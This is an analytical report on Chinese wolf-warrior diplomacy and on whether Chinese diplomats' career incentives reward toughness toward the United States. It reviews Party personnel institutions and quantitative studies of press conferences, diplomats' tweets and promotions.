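# Wolf-warrior diplomacy and Chinese officials' career incentives toward the United States

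## Who speaks for China to the United States, and what the career claim says

Wolf-warrior diplomacy is confrontational public language by Chinese diplomats. It became prominent in 2019 and takes its name from a series of Chinese action films. Many observers attribute it to ambition, arguing that Chinese officials advance by sounding tough toward the United States and suffer if they look weak. If they are right, an official who fears for his post might turn down a deal that would benefit his government, such as one on tariffs or the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

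The people whom Americans hear speaking for China mostly do not decide what China does, so the institutions have to come first.

### Who decides and who carries it out

The Chinese Communist Party governs China, and the state's ministries work under it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*, a briefing paper for the US Congress, the Party has 100.3 million members, a Central Committee of 205, a Politburo of 23 drawn from that committee, and a Politburo Standing Committee of seven, the country's top decision-making body. Xi Jinping heads all of these as general secretary and is also state president and commander of the armed forces.

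The Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission oversees foreign policy, including policy toward the United States. Xi chairs it, Premier Li Qiang is his deputy, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi directs its office. The ministers of commerce, defence, state security and public security are normally members too, as are the heads of the Party's propaganda and international departments. The commission rarely publicises its meetings, so outsiders learn little about whether or how its members disagree over US policy.

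In March 2018, the Party raised its foreign affairs "leading group" to a full commission. At the commission's first session two months later, Xi told members to set and coordinate policy, and called for inspections and follow-up so that officials would carry out the Party's decisions in full (Xi 2018, *Strengthen CPC Central Committee Leadership over Foreign Affairs*). He also called for stronger "training and management" of the officials involved. China's top foreign-policy official at the time likewise wrote, in an article translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, that authority over diplomacy lies with the Party's Central Committee.

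The legislature wrote this division of labour into law in 2023. Under *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (Xinhua, 2023), a "central leading body", in practice the commission, makes policy and supervises those who carry it out (Article 9). The foreign ministry conducts foreign affairs and directs the embassies (Articles 14 and 15). The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties, and the legislature ratifies the important ones. A diplomat in negotiations therefore ranks several levels below anyone who can commit the country.

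The foreign ministry is large for a central ministry, with an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 staff, and most of the Chinese officials foreigners know work there. Other bodies may also deal with foreign counterparts within their own fields. The Party's International Liaison Department handles relations with foreign political parties and has traditionally mattered more in dealings with communist states such as North Korea than with Western governments. The commerce ministry handles trade, the Ministry of State Security runs intelligence work, and the Ministry of Public Security runs the police. Most writing about tough-talking officials covers only the foreign ministry, but an American negotiating over export controls may face an official with a different boss and career path.

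### How the Party appoints and promotes

A cadre is an official whose appointment and promotion the Party controls. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the Party's Organization Department as its personnel agency, responsible for recruiting and training. The Party keeps a list of posts and decides who fills them, a method of Soviet origin called *nomenklatura*, meaning a list of names. The central list covers the top 5,000 positions in Party and state, according to Cliffipedia's *Organization Department of the Chinese Communist Party*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. In 2018, the department also absorbed the state bureau that had managed civil servants.

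The audience that matters to a diplomat's career is therefore his superiors. Chinese law requires diplomats to have professional knowledge, working ability and foreign language skills, as well as "good political quality" and loyalty. It does not require toughness, but a superior may well take tough talk as proof of loyalty, and the career claim relies on superiors doing so.

The 2023 law also gives officials reasons both to cooperate with foreigners and to be cautious. Article 6 obliges every citizen and institution to protect China's "dignity, honor and interests" when dealing with foreigners. Article 7 provides for honours for people who contribute outstandingly to international exchange and cooperation. Under Article 8, anyone who breaks the law in such dealings and harms the national interest is held accountable. On paper, an official can earn credit for cooperating, but "harm" is broad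 enough that a cautious official would want to know his superiors' view before offering anything.

### The films, the Zhao–Rice exchange and the older styles

*Wolf Warrior* (2015) and its 2017 sequel follow Rambo-like heroes who fight China's enemies at home and abroad. The sequel became the highest-grossing film in Chinese history at the time. According to The Wire China's *China's Wolfpack* (2021), one of the films carried the tagline that anyone who affronts China will pay, even from a thousand miles away.

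The standard early example of wolf-warrior diplomacy is a Twitter exchange on 13 July 2019 between Zhao Lijian, then a senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Pakistan, and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser. Zhao had posted about racial segregation in Washington, Rice called him a racist, and the two traded insults. The phrase "wolf warrior diplomacy" entered the Chinese media in the months that followed. Little was at stake between the two governments because Rice held no office, Zhao had no responsibility for American affairs, and neither was negotiating anything.

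Zhao's colleagues at the time were still writing about "win-win cooperation". He was calling criticism of China "dirty lies", and at first he seemed to be doing it on his own, according to the magazine profile *The Man Behind China's Aggressive New Voice*. That counts against the idea that the whole style began as an order from Beijing. It fits better with an account in which Zhao took a risk, his superiors liked the result and others noticed.

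Other cases came quickly. Jost (2024), in *Have China's Wolf Warriors Gone Extinct*, lists the Chinese ambassador to Sweden, who declared in November 2019 that China had fine wine for its friends and shotguns for its enemies. The Wire China reports that Sweden's foreign ministry summoned him more than 40 times in two years and that three Swedish parties wanted him expelled. Jost also lists the March 2021 talks in Alaska, where the senior diplomat Yang Jiechi publicly warned the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, not to "smear China's social system". Such displays won applause in China. Scobell and Li (2026), in *Where Did China's 'Wolf Warrior Diplomacy' Come From*, date the wave to 2019–2021, although individual outbursts have continued since.

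Writers usually contrast this with the style of Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s. His maxim, *taoguang yanghui*, meant roughly that China should hide its strength and bide its time. Diplomats who followed it avoided controversy and talked about cooperation.

The contrast is weaker in earlier periods. Zhou Enlai, the first foreign minister of the People's Republic, wanted diplomats to behave like the People's Liberation Army in civilian clothing. In Carnegie Council's *China's Civilian Army* (2021), the journalist Peter Martin explains that the new regime distrusted foreigners and had almost no friends, so it needed envoys who could meet outsiders without being won over by them. Zhou asked for complete loyalty, strict discipline and a "fighting spirit" whenever anyone challenged China's interests. Many of the first ambassadors were army officers with no diplomatic experience.

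So 2019 was a break with Deng's manner and in some ways a return to Zhou's. The Diplomat's *Is China Putting Wolf Warriors on a Leash* (2022) similarly judges that the stridency was new but the toughness was not. It also covers public criticism of the style by Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, which shows that at least one very senior diplomat thought the approach was a mistake.

### A kind of diplomat or a tactic?

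Chinese officials dislike the "wolf-warrior" label. Qin Gang, foreign minister in 2023, called it a "narrative trap", and the vice foreign minister Le Yucheng argued in 2020 that foreigners were coming to China's doorstep to insult it and that diplomats had no choice but to answer. Le's defence, whether or not it is right, is an alternative to the career explanation. A diplomat may speak harshly because someone has just attacked his country, with no thought of promotion.

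Scobell, Li and McFarland raise a different objection in *Who Are China's Diplomats*, a report for Georgetown University's Institute for the Study of Diplomacy. They assembled data on 169 serving ambassadors and looked separately at the political leaders above them, whom they call "diplomats-in-chief". They found that the diplomatic corps has grown more professional with each generation, with better education and stronger foreign languages, and they see no rising group of combative nationalists. They conclude that "wolf warrior" describes a long-standing Party tactic, not the diplomats as a group or a new generation of them. They also describe the foreign ministry as the Party's diplomatic arm more than the state's.

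*China's Wolf Warriors Aren't the Majority of the Pack* (The Diplomat, 2022) analyzed Chinese diplomats' Twitter messages. Most Chinese officials on the platform, unlike the famous few, did not use wolf-warrior language, and most of their posts were positive in tone.

If wolf warriors were a type of person, promotion would fill the ministry with them, and the tone would be hard to reverse. If harshness is a tactic, leaders can order more of it one year and less the next, and the same person can deliver both. Career incentives would still matter, but they would reward obedience to the current line, and a diplomat who stayed harsh after Beijing had asked for calm would hurt their own prospects.

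The Georgetown evidence cannot settle this alone, because biographies record where ambassadors studied and served but not why one of them chose to be rude on a given day. An ambassador who is a highly educated linguist can also be as ambitious as anyone else.

### The career claim in four steps

Ange Vaucher makes a recent version of the career claim in *What are China's New Wolf Warriors Really Fighting For*, a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute. His example is Xue Jian, the Chinese consul general in Osaka, who responded to the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan in November 2025 with a post about cutting off a "dirty neck". Vaucher suggests that backing such a message may help senior diplomats position themselves at a time of purges and promotions. Like most versions of the claim, this is a plausible interpretation of motive, and he does not trace any diplomat's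 promotion to harsh language.

Spelled out, the claim has four parts, and any of them can be false while the others are true:

1. Superiors want toughness and can see it.
2. Tough officials do better in their careers.
3. Officials who look soft do worse.
4. Officials therefore withhold offers they would otherwise make.

Whether superiors want toughness is the easiest part to study, because the Party publishes many of its demands and diplomats do much of their talking in public. The evidence includes speeches, inspection findings and personnel moves, such as the Party's 2019 decision to put an outsider in charge of its organisation inside the foreign ministry. Researchers can also check whether diplomats' language shifts after a signal from the top. Brazys, Dukalskis and Müller did this with more than 200,000 tweets, looking for changes after the Politburo held a session on China's communication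 abroad in May 2021. Superiors can read a diplomat's tweets directly, but they learn how firm he was in a closed meeting from cables and from colleagues who were there, so an incentive to sound tough in public need not carry over fully to the negotiating room.

Testing whether tough officials rise faster requires comparing them with milder colleagues of the same rank and age. Famous cases are not enough, because those officials became famous for being tough and no one collects cases of mild ones. Job assignments also complicate the comparison. A ministry spokesman has to sound combative, and ministries tend to give that job to people they already rate highly. Zhao Lijian's career can be used to support either side, since he became a spokesman but later moved to a quieter department.

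A ministry could ruin the careers of diplomats who seem soft without rewarding those who are tough. Its diplomats would then be safest saying as little as possible in approved phrases, which is roughly how most of them talked before 2019. Good evidence that softness is punished would be a stalled or ruined career and a credible reason for it. Such evidence is hard to find because the Party seldom gives detailed reasons and, if the fear works, few officials will ever look soft enough to be punished.

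Only the last part of the claim has consequences for other countries, and it is where harsh words most need to be distinguished from hard policy. Performative toughness is harsh public language meant mainly for superiors or the public at home, whatever its effect abroad. A concession is something a negotiator gives the other side, such as information, an admission, a limit on conduct or a right to check. You can't infer much about one from the other. From about 2009, China stepped up its sea patrols and military presence in disputed waters while keeping a diplomatic tone toward its neighbours. Vaucher thinks fierce language can also make restraint easier, because it eases the pressure to act at once and leaves Beijing room for a calibrated response. But in 2025 China followed its insults against Japan with export controls.

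Showing that officials withhold offers for the sake of their careers requires evidence that they had offers to make. A negotiator who offers nothing may lack the authority to offer anything, in which case his instructions explain the result better than his ambitions. Draft texts, memoirs and accounts of the same meeting from both delegations would help. It would also help to compare talks that Xi has visibly endorsed with talks where officials could be blamed for making concessions. If the same people offer more when they have Xi's protection, fear of blame becomes a more plausible explanation, although his endorsement may also bring new instructions.

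Chinese diplomats regularly tell foreigners that an angry public would mistake concession for weakness. Peter Martin regards this as equal parts truth and negotiating tactic, according to a review of his book in China Books Review. An American who hears it in negotiations cannot easily tell which it is, so the diplomats' word alone is not enough to establish the claim.

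## How the Party tells diplomats to be tough, and how their language responds

Xi Jinping has openly asked his diplomats to be tough. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that in 2019 he instructed them to show more "spirit of struggle". According to China Media Project, which studies Chinese official media, he used the word "struggle" 56 times that September in a speech to young cadres at the Central Party School, where the Party trains its officials. Two months later, Wang Yi repeated the message to current and former diplomats at a conference for the foreign ministry's 70th anniversary. One participant told Reuters that nobody had told them to have a stronger fighting spirit before. However, Zhou Enlai had demanded the same of the ministry's first diplomats seventy years earlier.

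The Party demands "fighting spirit", its phrase for readiness to struggle against opponents, from cadres in every field. The phrase alone gives diplomats little idea of what to say about the United States. They had to work that out from what the Party was doing inside their ministry, where it was very active in 2019.

### Qi Yu and the inspection

On 29 January 2019, the foreign ministry updated the leadership page of its website, without a formal announcement, to show Qi Yu as its new Party secretary, the official who runs the Party organisation inside the ministry. Qi was a deputy head of the Organization Department, the Party's personnel agency. The Diplomat's *What Does Qi Yu's Surprising Appointment Mean for China's Foreign Ministry* (2019) traces his career back to 1983 and finds only jobs in or connected with that department, and no experience of foreign affairs. His recent predecessors,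 including Wang Yi, had all been veteran diplomats. Shi and Mai's *Diplomatic novice picked for top Communist Party job at China's foreign ministry* reported that Qi ranked third in the ministry and took charge of its personnel affairs. Diplomats who wanted a better post now had to satisfy an official whose expertise was in judging other officials' loyalty.

The press was nearly right to call the appointment unprecedented. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had also brought in a Party chief from outside, but he chose Dai Bingguo from the Party's international department, where Dai already dealt with foreigners.

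Zhang Lifan, a political commentator in Beijing, guessed that the leadership blamed China's worsening foreign relations on weak Party-building in the ministry rather than on its own decisions. If he was right, Xi sent Qi to improve discipline. Neither Zhang nor the other analysts in these reports thought Qi's job was to make diplomats ruder.

*Unpacking China's Wolf Warrior Diplomacy*, by three researchers in Japan (Lim, Ito and Zhang, 2025), gives the fullest account of what Qi did next. He held study sessions and told an expanded meeting of the ministry's Party committee that diplomats must follow the Party centre "both in thought and action". In June 2019, he opened a ministry-wide education campaign and called for "new spirit and new conduct". From 11 September to 25 November, the Party's discipline commission inspected the ministry. In such inspections, a central team judges whether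 a ministry follows the leadership's instructions.

The team reported in January 2020 and gave the ministry what Lim and colleagues call a "failing grade". It found that the ministry had not properly absorbed or carried out Xi's doctrine on diplomacy and other central directives. Qi responded with new systems and rules, and in November 2020 the ministry's Party committee published a notice on the progress of its corrections.

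The inspectors were complaining about poor obedience. Lim and colleagues think the ministry took this as a demand for an "active response" to the leadership in place of "passive servility". Harsh public language is an obvious and easy way for an official to show active obedience to a leader who keeps asking for struggle. It is reasonable to infer that diplomats thought this way, but the inspectors did not order anyone to be harsh in their published criticism.

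### What the personnel rules reward

The general rules for cadres also put obedience first. An older list from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *《党政领导干部选拔任用工作条例》规定的6项基本条件*, sets six conditions for leading cadres, including close agreement with the Party centre, practical experience, clean conduct and respect for collective decisions. None of the six mentions struggle, though a demand that cadres withstand "storms" comes closest. The guiding doctrines listed end with Hu Jintao's, so the conditions predate the addition of Xi's.

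The later selection regulations, *党政领导干部选拔任用工作条例* (2022, in a copy posted that year by a Chinese research academy), name Xi's doctrine as a guide and put political standards first. Under them, the Party is to promote cadres who dare to take responsibility and have outstanding results. The matching appraisal rules, *党政领导干部考核工作条例* (2022), cover State Council departments, which include the foreign ministry. Appraisers concentrate on how well officials carry out the Party centre's major decisions, and rewards and punishments are based on the results.

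Another set of rules, *推进领导干部能上能下规定* (2022), covers moving unsuitable officials out of their posts. The first ground it lists is weak political ability, which includes failing to carry out the centre's decisions in full.

Under rules like these, a superior can punish a diplomat for softness while Xi is calling for struggle, and for an outburst if Xi asks for calm.

### Scoring 27 years of press conferences

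Lim and colleagues set out to date the change in tone without deciding beforehand which event had caused it. They split 6,892 transcripts of the foreign ministry's press conferences, from January 1997 to December 2023, into 34,607 exchanges, each a reporter's question and the spokesperson's answer. They scored each exchange by taking a weighted average of its words' values in a Chinese dictionary that rates words as positive or negative, so a higher score means a more positive tone. They also separated exchanges that mention members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, from the rest.

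The method is easy to repeat, but it measures gloomy words as well as hostile ones. The lowest score in the collection went to a 2003 exchange about deaths from SARS. The ten lowest also include condolences for a crush at a football stadium in El Salvador and for floods in Brazil. One of the ten highest scores went to an October 2012 answer defending Chinese patrol ships near the Diaoyu islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus. Because each exchange includes the question, a run of hostile questions can also lower the average even when the spokesperson's language hasn't changed.

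Monthly averages smooth out much of this, and the researchers checked them against a second measure. It scores words by how closely their use resembles that of a few words chosen to mark friendly or confrontational language. A higher score means harsher language, so the two measures should move in opposite directions. They did, with a monthly correlation of −0.60, which is decent but far from perfect agreement.

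The next step was to look for change points, dates at which a statistical test finds that the average or spread of a series has shifted. Both measures show tone toward OECD countries worsening twice and then partly recovering:

| Shift in tone toward OECD countries | Dictionary measure | Second measure | Nearest Party interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher | July 2019 | June 2019 | Qi Yu's appointment, January 2019 |
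| Harsher again | February 2020 | April 2020 | Inspection report, January 2020 |
| Somewhat milder | September 2022 | August 2022 | Politburo session on China's image, May 2021; Zhao Lijian's move to another department, January 2023 |

The dates vary by one or two months depending on the measure. Even within the dictionary results, the date of the second worsening is January 2020 in the paper's text but February in the note under its chart. By the end of 2023, tone toward OECD countries had partly recovered but was still worse than before July 2019.

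Tone toward the rest of the world stayed at about 0.1 throughout. Pandemic words like "virus" in press conferences probably lowered the scores somewhat, but if they were the only cause of the decline, the scores for poorer countries would have fallen too.

The tone was least positive in exchanges that mentioned the United States. From January 2020 to December 2022, these exchanges averaged 0.047, compared with 0.051 for the rest of North America (mostly Canada), 0.069 for Europe, 0.070 for Japan and 0.089 for Africa. The American figure is about half the study's baseline average of 0.101. It is still above zero because Chinese spokespeople often use words like "cooperation" and "stability", even in bad years.

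Lim and colleagues also looked for words that distinguish the harsh period. They labelled an exchange as wolf-warrior text if it took place between January 2020 and September 2022, mentioned an OECD country and scored below the baseline average. They then used a statistical model to find the words that best predicted the label. When the model was limited to eight words, the strongest predictors were "smear" and "politicians", followed by two terms for the United States. In a larger version, "responsibility for a crime" ranked first and "Hong Kong-related" fairly high. "National sovereignty" had only a weak effect, and "core interests" and "territory" were more typical of other periods.

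The texts were selected partly for their negative words, so negative words were bound to predict them to some extent. The model is also a poor detector, since only about a tenth of the exchanges carried the label and it missed many of those. More interestingly, the harsh language had little to do with any particular Chinese demand. Lim and colleagues conclude that it was mostly a way of condemning American criticism and did not put forward a distinct foreign-policy agenda. An American negotiator would have learned from it that Beijing was angry, but not much about what Beijing might trade.

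### Was the Party's intervention the cause?

Lim and colleagues infer that the Party's growing intervention in the ministry was probably the main driver, ahead of popular nationalism or tension with other countries. They say they have not established causation, and there are good reasons to accept that caveat.

The dictionary measure shows no change point between August 2009 and July 2019, although that decade included the 2012 island dispute with Japan and the start of the American trade war in 2018. Tone then worsened twice within about seven months, as Qi was disciplining the ministry and the inspectors were delivering their verdict. On this measure, the timing suggests that foreign tension alone was not enough to produce wolf warriors, and that pressure from the Party may have contributed.

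But the July 2019 shift came before the inspection began and before Xi's 56 mentions of struggle and Wang Yi's speech to the diplomats. The only public steps that preceded it were Qi's appointment and his early campaigns. Xi's instruction to diplomats may also have come earlier, but China Media Project's summary of the Reuters report dates it only to 2019. July 2019 was also a month of mass protests in Hong Kong, which Beijing blamed on American interference. The trade war was intensifying, and Washington had recently put the technology company Huawei on an export blacklist. The second worsening came a few weeks after the inspection report, but it also coincided with the outbreak of Covid-19.

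The earlier low point, around 2000, also fits poorly with the Party explanation. It is the only other time in the 27 years that tone toward rich countries fell so far, and it followed the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The data for those years are thin, so the exact scores may be unreliable. Still, a foreign crisis seems to have made the ministry's language harsher once without someone like Qi Yu or a comparable inspection.

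The easing of September 2022 also does not match any intervention well. It came more than a year after the Politburo session on China's image and four months before Zhao lost his spokesman's job. Tension makes it just as hard to explain, because Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan had caused a serious crisis only weeks earlier.

The researchers list five occasions between 2018 and 2023 when the leadership intervened in the ministry. For each one, they compared tone toward OECD countries with tone toward others, before and after, and a footnote reports an effect at all five. Because the test came out positive at every date they tried, it cannot show which date mattered.

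The change appears earlier when hostility is counted differently. Yaoyao Dai and Luwei Rose Luqiu (2022) trained a computer model on press-conference answers that people had marked as hostile, meaning offensive, combative or insulting, and applied it to two decades of transcripts. China Media Project reports that they found a pronounced rise from 2012, the year Xi took over the Party, and record levels in 2019 and 2020. Lim and colleagues say the same study shows a sharp increase since 2018. Both dates are before Qi's arrival, so he cannot have started the trend. This study and the one that dates the change later could both be right, because a growing minority of insulting answers need not shift the average of all answers by much.

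Dai and Luqiu also found that spokespersons were more likely to be hostile on what China calls its core interests, including Taiwan, sovereignty and human rights. This seems slightly at odds with the weak result for "national sovereignty" in the vocabulary test. The likely explanation is that a spokesperson answering a question about Hong Kong can be furious about sovereignty without using the phrase.

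This evidence best fits the view that outside events gave diplomats something to be angry about, and Party pressure made it safer and more useful to show that anger. These dates can't show how much each contributed. That would require comparing the foreign ministry with another Chinese body that faced the same American pressure but had no inspection and no appointee like Qi Yu.

### A common line at the podium, more variety online

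Lim and colleagues also compared their scores by spokesperson and found no pronounced differences. In the harsh years, more than one spokesperson gave negative answers.

The spokespersons' similar scores fit shared instructions better than individual bids for promotion. Spokespersons presumably differ in ambition and in how much risk they will accept. If each chose a tone to win promotion, some would gamble on harshness while others kept to the old manner, and their scores would diverge. But they also faced the same news and the same reporters, which would make their scores more similar even without shared instructions.

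The finding counts against the idea that diplomats act on their own initiative, but not against career incentives in general, because rewards for obedience would make ambitious and timid diplomats sound alike.

Individual diplomats had more freedom in what they said on Twitter. It is blocked in China, so its readers are mostly foreigners. Luqiu has said that Zhao was less offensive at official press conferences than on Twitter. If so, the official setting evidently restrained him, since his ambitions were the same in both places.

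Most of his colleagues did not use the extra freedom. In The Diplomat's analysis of more than 13,000 tweets by Chinese ambassadors, only about 5 per cent contained angry, wolf-warrior language. The tweets ran from June 2019 to July 2020, which includes both months when Lim and colleagues found language at the ministry's press conferences getting harsher. Ambassadors seldom wrote the angry messages themselves, and many forwarded posts by Zhao or Hua Chunying, another ministry spokesperson. Forwarding a well-known colleague's attack is a low-risk way to look loyal. The few ambassadors who used such language often were mainly in countries on bad terms with Washington, such as Venezuela and Iran, so their posting may explain their language as much as their own inclinations do.

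The 5 per cent figure covers ambassadors in one year and leaves out the spokespersons in Beijing, so it should not be generalised to all Chinese diplomats. A broader study has similar findings. In *Strategic Profiles and Tactical Shifts*, Sullivan, Struve and Wang (2025) sampled 3,846 tweets posted by 187 official accounts between January 2017 and July 2022. They sampled by week and by account so that the most active accounts would not dominate. They coded each tweet by hand for its subject, the place it concerned, its purpose and its assertiveness, then used a statistical method to group tweets with shared features.

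The messages fell into five styles. Two were mild. One passed on information, mostly about economics and technology, and the other promoted Chinese culture and tourism. Two more disputed foreign claims, one about places such as Xinjiang and Hong Kong and the other about Taiwan. The fifth, which Sullivan and colleagues call the "Provoker", combined criticism and provocation with frequent mentions of the United States and the West. It comes closest to the popular idea of a wolf warrior. The mild styles dominated throughout, and the other three appeared in short bursts.

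All three assertive styles increased together in mid-to-late 2019. Lim and colleagues found roughly the same date using different material and a different method, so the shift looks real. Sullivan and colleagues link it to tension with the United States, the Huawei ban and the Hong Kong protests. They also see the simultaneous rise as a sign of deliberate coordination. That is possible, but diplomats reading the same alarming news might well have reacted at the same time without an order.

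### When Xi asked for a "lovable" China

In May 2021, Xi told a Politburo study session that China should present a more "trustworthy, lovable and respectable" image. His remarks were a good test of whether diplomats adjust their tone to please the top leader, although the signal was mixed. The official summary also included the phrase "public opinion struggle", and the expert who addressed the session was Zhang Weiwei, a professor known for urging China to be more confident and to play up the West's faults.

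In *Leader of the Pack*, Brazys, Dukalskis and Müller (2022) used that announcement as a test. They had people classify 1,000 tweets as friendly, neutral or wolf-warrior, used the results to choose marker words, and scored the full set with the kind of scaling method that Lim and colleagues later borrowed. They had no group of diplomats who had missed the announcement, so they compared accounts in OECD countries with all the others, reasoning that the message was meant mainly for diplomats facing Western audiences.

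Over the following months, the OECD accounts became friendlier relative to the others by about 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers illustrate a difference of this size, which few readers would notice, with two tweets. One says that the study of Covid-19's origins calls for "international collaboration, not blame". The other, slightly friendlier, reports that more countries are approving Chinese vaccines.

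Because the result is relative, it does not show that Chinese diplomacy as a whole calmed down, and in some respects it seems to have done the opposite. Sullivan and colleagues found that assertive tweets increased again in the second half of 2021, around the Party's centenary and arguments over the origins of the virus. The clearest spike in Brazys and colleagues' series came in late March 2021, right after the angry Alaska talks, and was plainer than any change after the study session led by Xi.

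The Party kept calling for struggle even as diplomats' tone eased. In 2021, Qi Yu was still telling diplomats to be "brave and good at fighting", as Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. In October 2022, one month after the measured softening, Vice-Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that diplomats would continue to "harness this fighting spirit", according to The Star's *China's foreign ministry defends fighting spirit of its diplomats* (2022). How often leaders mention struggle is therefore an unreliable guide to how diplomats will talk, and diplomats must be getting at least part of their guidance some other way.

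At the end of 2023, Xi used "struggle" five times in a speech to a conference of China's envoys and also asked them to make "broad and deep friendships", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Xi urges Chinese envoys to create diplomatic iron army*. In its account of the conference, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for loyal diplomats with the "courage and ability to carry on our fight".

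Brazys and colleagues' tweet data end in October 2021, Sullivan and colleagues' in July 2022, and Lim and colleagues' transcripts in December 2023. These studies therefore can't show how the ministry's tone toward the United States has changed since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Claims that it has become harsher or milder rest on individual examples.

Instructions since then have made the same double demand. Chinascope's *China's Foreign Minister Calls for "Fighting Spirit" in Diplomacy* summarises a People's Daily article in which Wang Yi called for "upholding the fighting spirit" and also described China's work to promote stable relations with the United States. In December 2025, he asked for a politically loyal "Diplomatic Iron Army" whose account of China would be "refreshing to the ears and eyes" of the world. The consultancy Trivium China (2025) doubted he would get both,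 because diplomats will find it hard to be refreshing while they are "terrified of stepping out of line".

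## Whether tough diplomats are promoted

Judging whether toughness helps a Chinese diplomat's career requires knowing what helps Chinese diplomats in general. *The Politics of Promotion in China's Foreign Policy Bureaucracy* (2025), by Tyler Jost and Yucong Li of Brown University, is the first quantitative study of that question. Jost and Li did not measure toughness, so their results bear on the career claim only indirectly. But their data include hundreds of diplomats unknown outside the ministry, whom arguments based on famous diplomats leave out.

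### What usually helps

Jost and Li tried to identify everyone who served as an ambassador, assistant foreign minister or higher between 1949 and 2023. They found 1,357 people and recorded 11,296 appointments, using the ministry's website, a Chinese dictionary of diplomacy, memoirs and similar sources. Only 180 of them, about 13 per cent, reached the rank of vice-minister. That rank includes vice foreign ministers, holders of some posts in the Party's foreign affairs bodies, and ambassadors to a few countries that matter most to China, such as the United States, Russia and France. Zhao Lijian, the most famous wolf warrior, is not in the data because he never rose high enough.

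For the analysis, they treated each diplomat in each year as a separate case and recorded whether he reached vice-minister rank that year. Anyone who did so then left the pool. They used logistic regression, which in simplified form looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + b₁ × (share of senior postings abroad) + b₂ × (disputes) + b₃ × (treaties) + controls

Here p is the chance of promotion in that year, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The baseline varies between Party congresses and with the diplomat's time in the senior ranks, so a first-year ambassador is not compared directly with a sixth-year one. The fuller versions add controls for sex, military service, higher education, early work in the Party's International Liaison Department and having a parent in the elite. They also count junior postings in priority countries as a rough measure of talent, since the ministry presumably sends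 promising young people there.

The clearest result is that diplomats who spend more of their senior careers abroad are less likely to be promoted, which is a finding about where they work rather than how tough they are. One standard deviation more time abroad, a typical difference between diplomats, is associated with 48 per cent lower odds of promotion. For example, if a diplomat had a 2 per cent chance of promotion each year, 48 per cent lower odds would mean a chance of about 1 per cent. Over ten years, he would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of reaching vice-minister instead of 18 per cent.

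The link is stronger after 1982, when the ministry was becoming more professional. This is odd for an organisation whose main business is abroad. Before taking office, China's twelve foreign ministers had spent, on average, more than twice as long in assignments at home as overseas.

Jost and Li offer two explanations. The first is that people in Beijing get to know the superiors who decide promotions. They counted a tie whenever two diplomats had worked in the same embassy or department at the same time. Among diplomats competing for vice-minister, each additional standard deviation of time abroad went with 14 per cent fewer ties to senior officials. The second explanation is that the Party doubts the loyalty of people who have lived among foreigners for too long.

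The study tested the loyalty explanation on the assumption that suspicion should hurt careers most when politics at home is unstable. It treated the Great Leap Forward, the Cultural Revolution, 1989 and the leadership change of 2012 as unstable, and found that time abroad did not hurt careers more in those years. The test is fairly weak, because only two of the unstable years fall after 1982 and because a Party that always distrusts foreign influence would produce the same result. Still, the evidence for connections is better than the evidence for suspicion.

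If distance from Beijing is the problem, a rude post online could be an easy way for an ambassador to get noticed there. This is a guess, but it would explain why some of the loudest wolf warriors worked in embassies and consulates. Tweets by their colleagues show that most did not try it.

### Disputes, treaties and the career claim

The result closest to the career claim comes from Jost and Li, who counted the military disputes between China and another state that coincided with each diplomat's assignments. They counted treaties signed in the same way, from a collection of 7,066. After 1982, diplomats with more experience of disputes were more likely to be promoted to vice-minister, while treaty experience showed no systematic link to promotion. In a version of the model that leaves out diplomats who are still serving, each additional dispute was associated with about 45 per cent higher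 odds of promotion. That would raise a 2 per cent yearly chance to just under 3 per cent.

Among the 139 officials eligible for minister rank, treaty experience is associated with lower chances of promotion in the full sample, while dispute experience has no consistent effect. These results suggest that dispute experience is better for a diplomat's career than treaty experience, at least early on. Similarly, a University of Oxford summary of a talk by Jost says that managing conflicts may help promotion more than managing cooperation does. The published article, however, describes the evidence on both kinds of experience as mixed.

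The caution is justified because military disputes are rare and most diplomats in the data have never held a post that coincided with one, so the result must depend on a small number of careers. Jost and Li also ran a version that counted only disputes that ended well for China, meaning that China won, the other side yielded or the two compromised. They found little evidence that these disputes helped diplomats win promotion. If the Party were rewarding diplomats for standing firm and getting results, this count should have predicted promotion better than the count of all disputes.

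Treaties might also not help because many of the 7,066 must have been routine, and a long list of them may only mean that a diplomat served somewhere quiet. Jost and Li looked separately at treaties with priority countries and found no benefit there either. None of the officials who became ministers had overseen a treaty with one of those countries while holding a vice-minister post. This is suggestive, but there are very few ministers.

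The bigger problem is that the regressions stop in 2014, five years before the wolf-warrior period, because the data on international disputes run out. They also don't measure what diplomats said or how they said it, and handling a dispute often means calming it down rather than being harsh. Jost and Li's own example is Yang Jiechi, who as ambassador in Washington helped manage tensions in 2001 after an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Yang later became foreign minister. He was already at the top when he lectured Antony Blinken in Alaska in 2021, so the lecture can't explain his rise.

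The ministry may also send its best people to its most difficult posts. If so, an ambassador who is promoted after serving during a crisis might have been promoted anyway. The control for junior postings should account for some of this, but junior postings are a crude measure of talent.

### Spokespersons and dismissals

If the Party rewarded visible toughness, spokespersons should benefit most, since arguing with foreign reporters is part of their job. Jost and Li found that former spokespersons reach vice-minister rank more often than other senior diplomats, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for other characteristics. They conclude that the difference probably comes from the kind of people who become spokespersons.

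The estimate is imprecise, though. Its margin of error runs from about half the odds of other diplomats to more than four times those odds, so it doesn't rule out a real advantage. The data also omit any spokesperson who never reached ambassador or assistant minister, which would make the job look better for careers than it is.

The study also tested whether spokespersons gain from serving during disputes. If anything, ambassadors gained instead. This fits poorly with the idea that careers depend on defending China loudly in a crisis, because ambassadors do most of their work in private, while spokespersons work on camera. This finding also covers the years before 2015.

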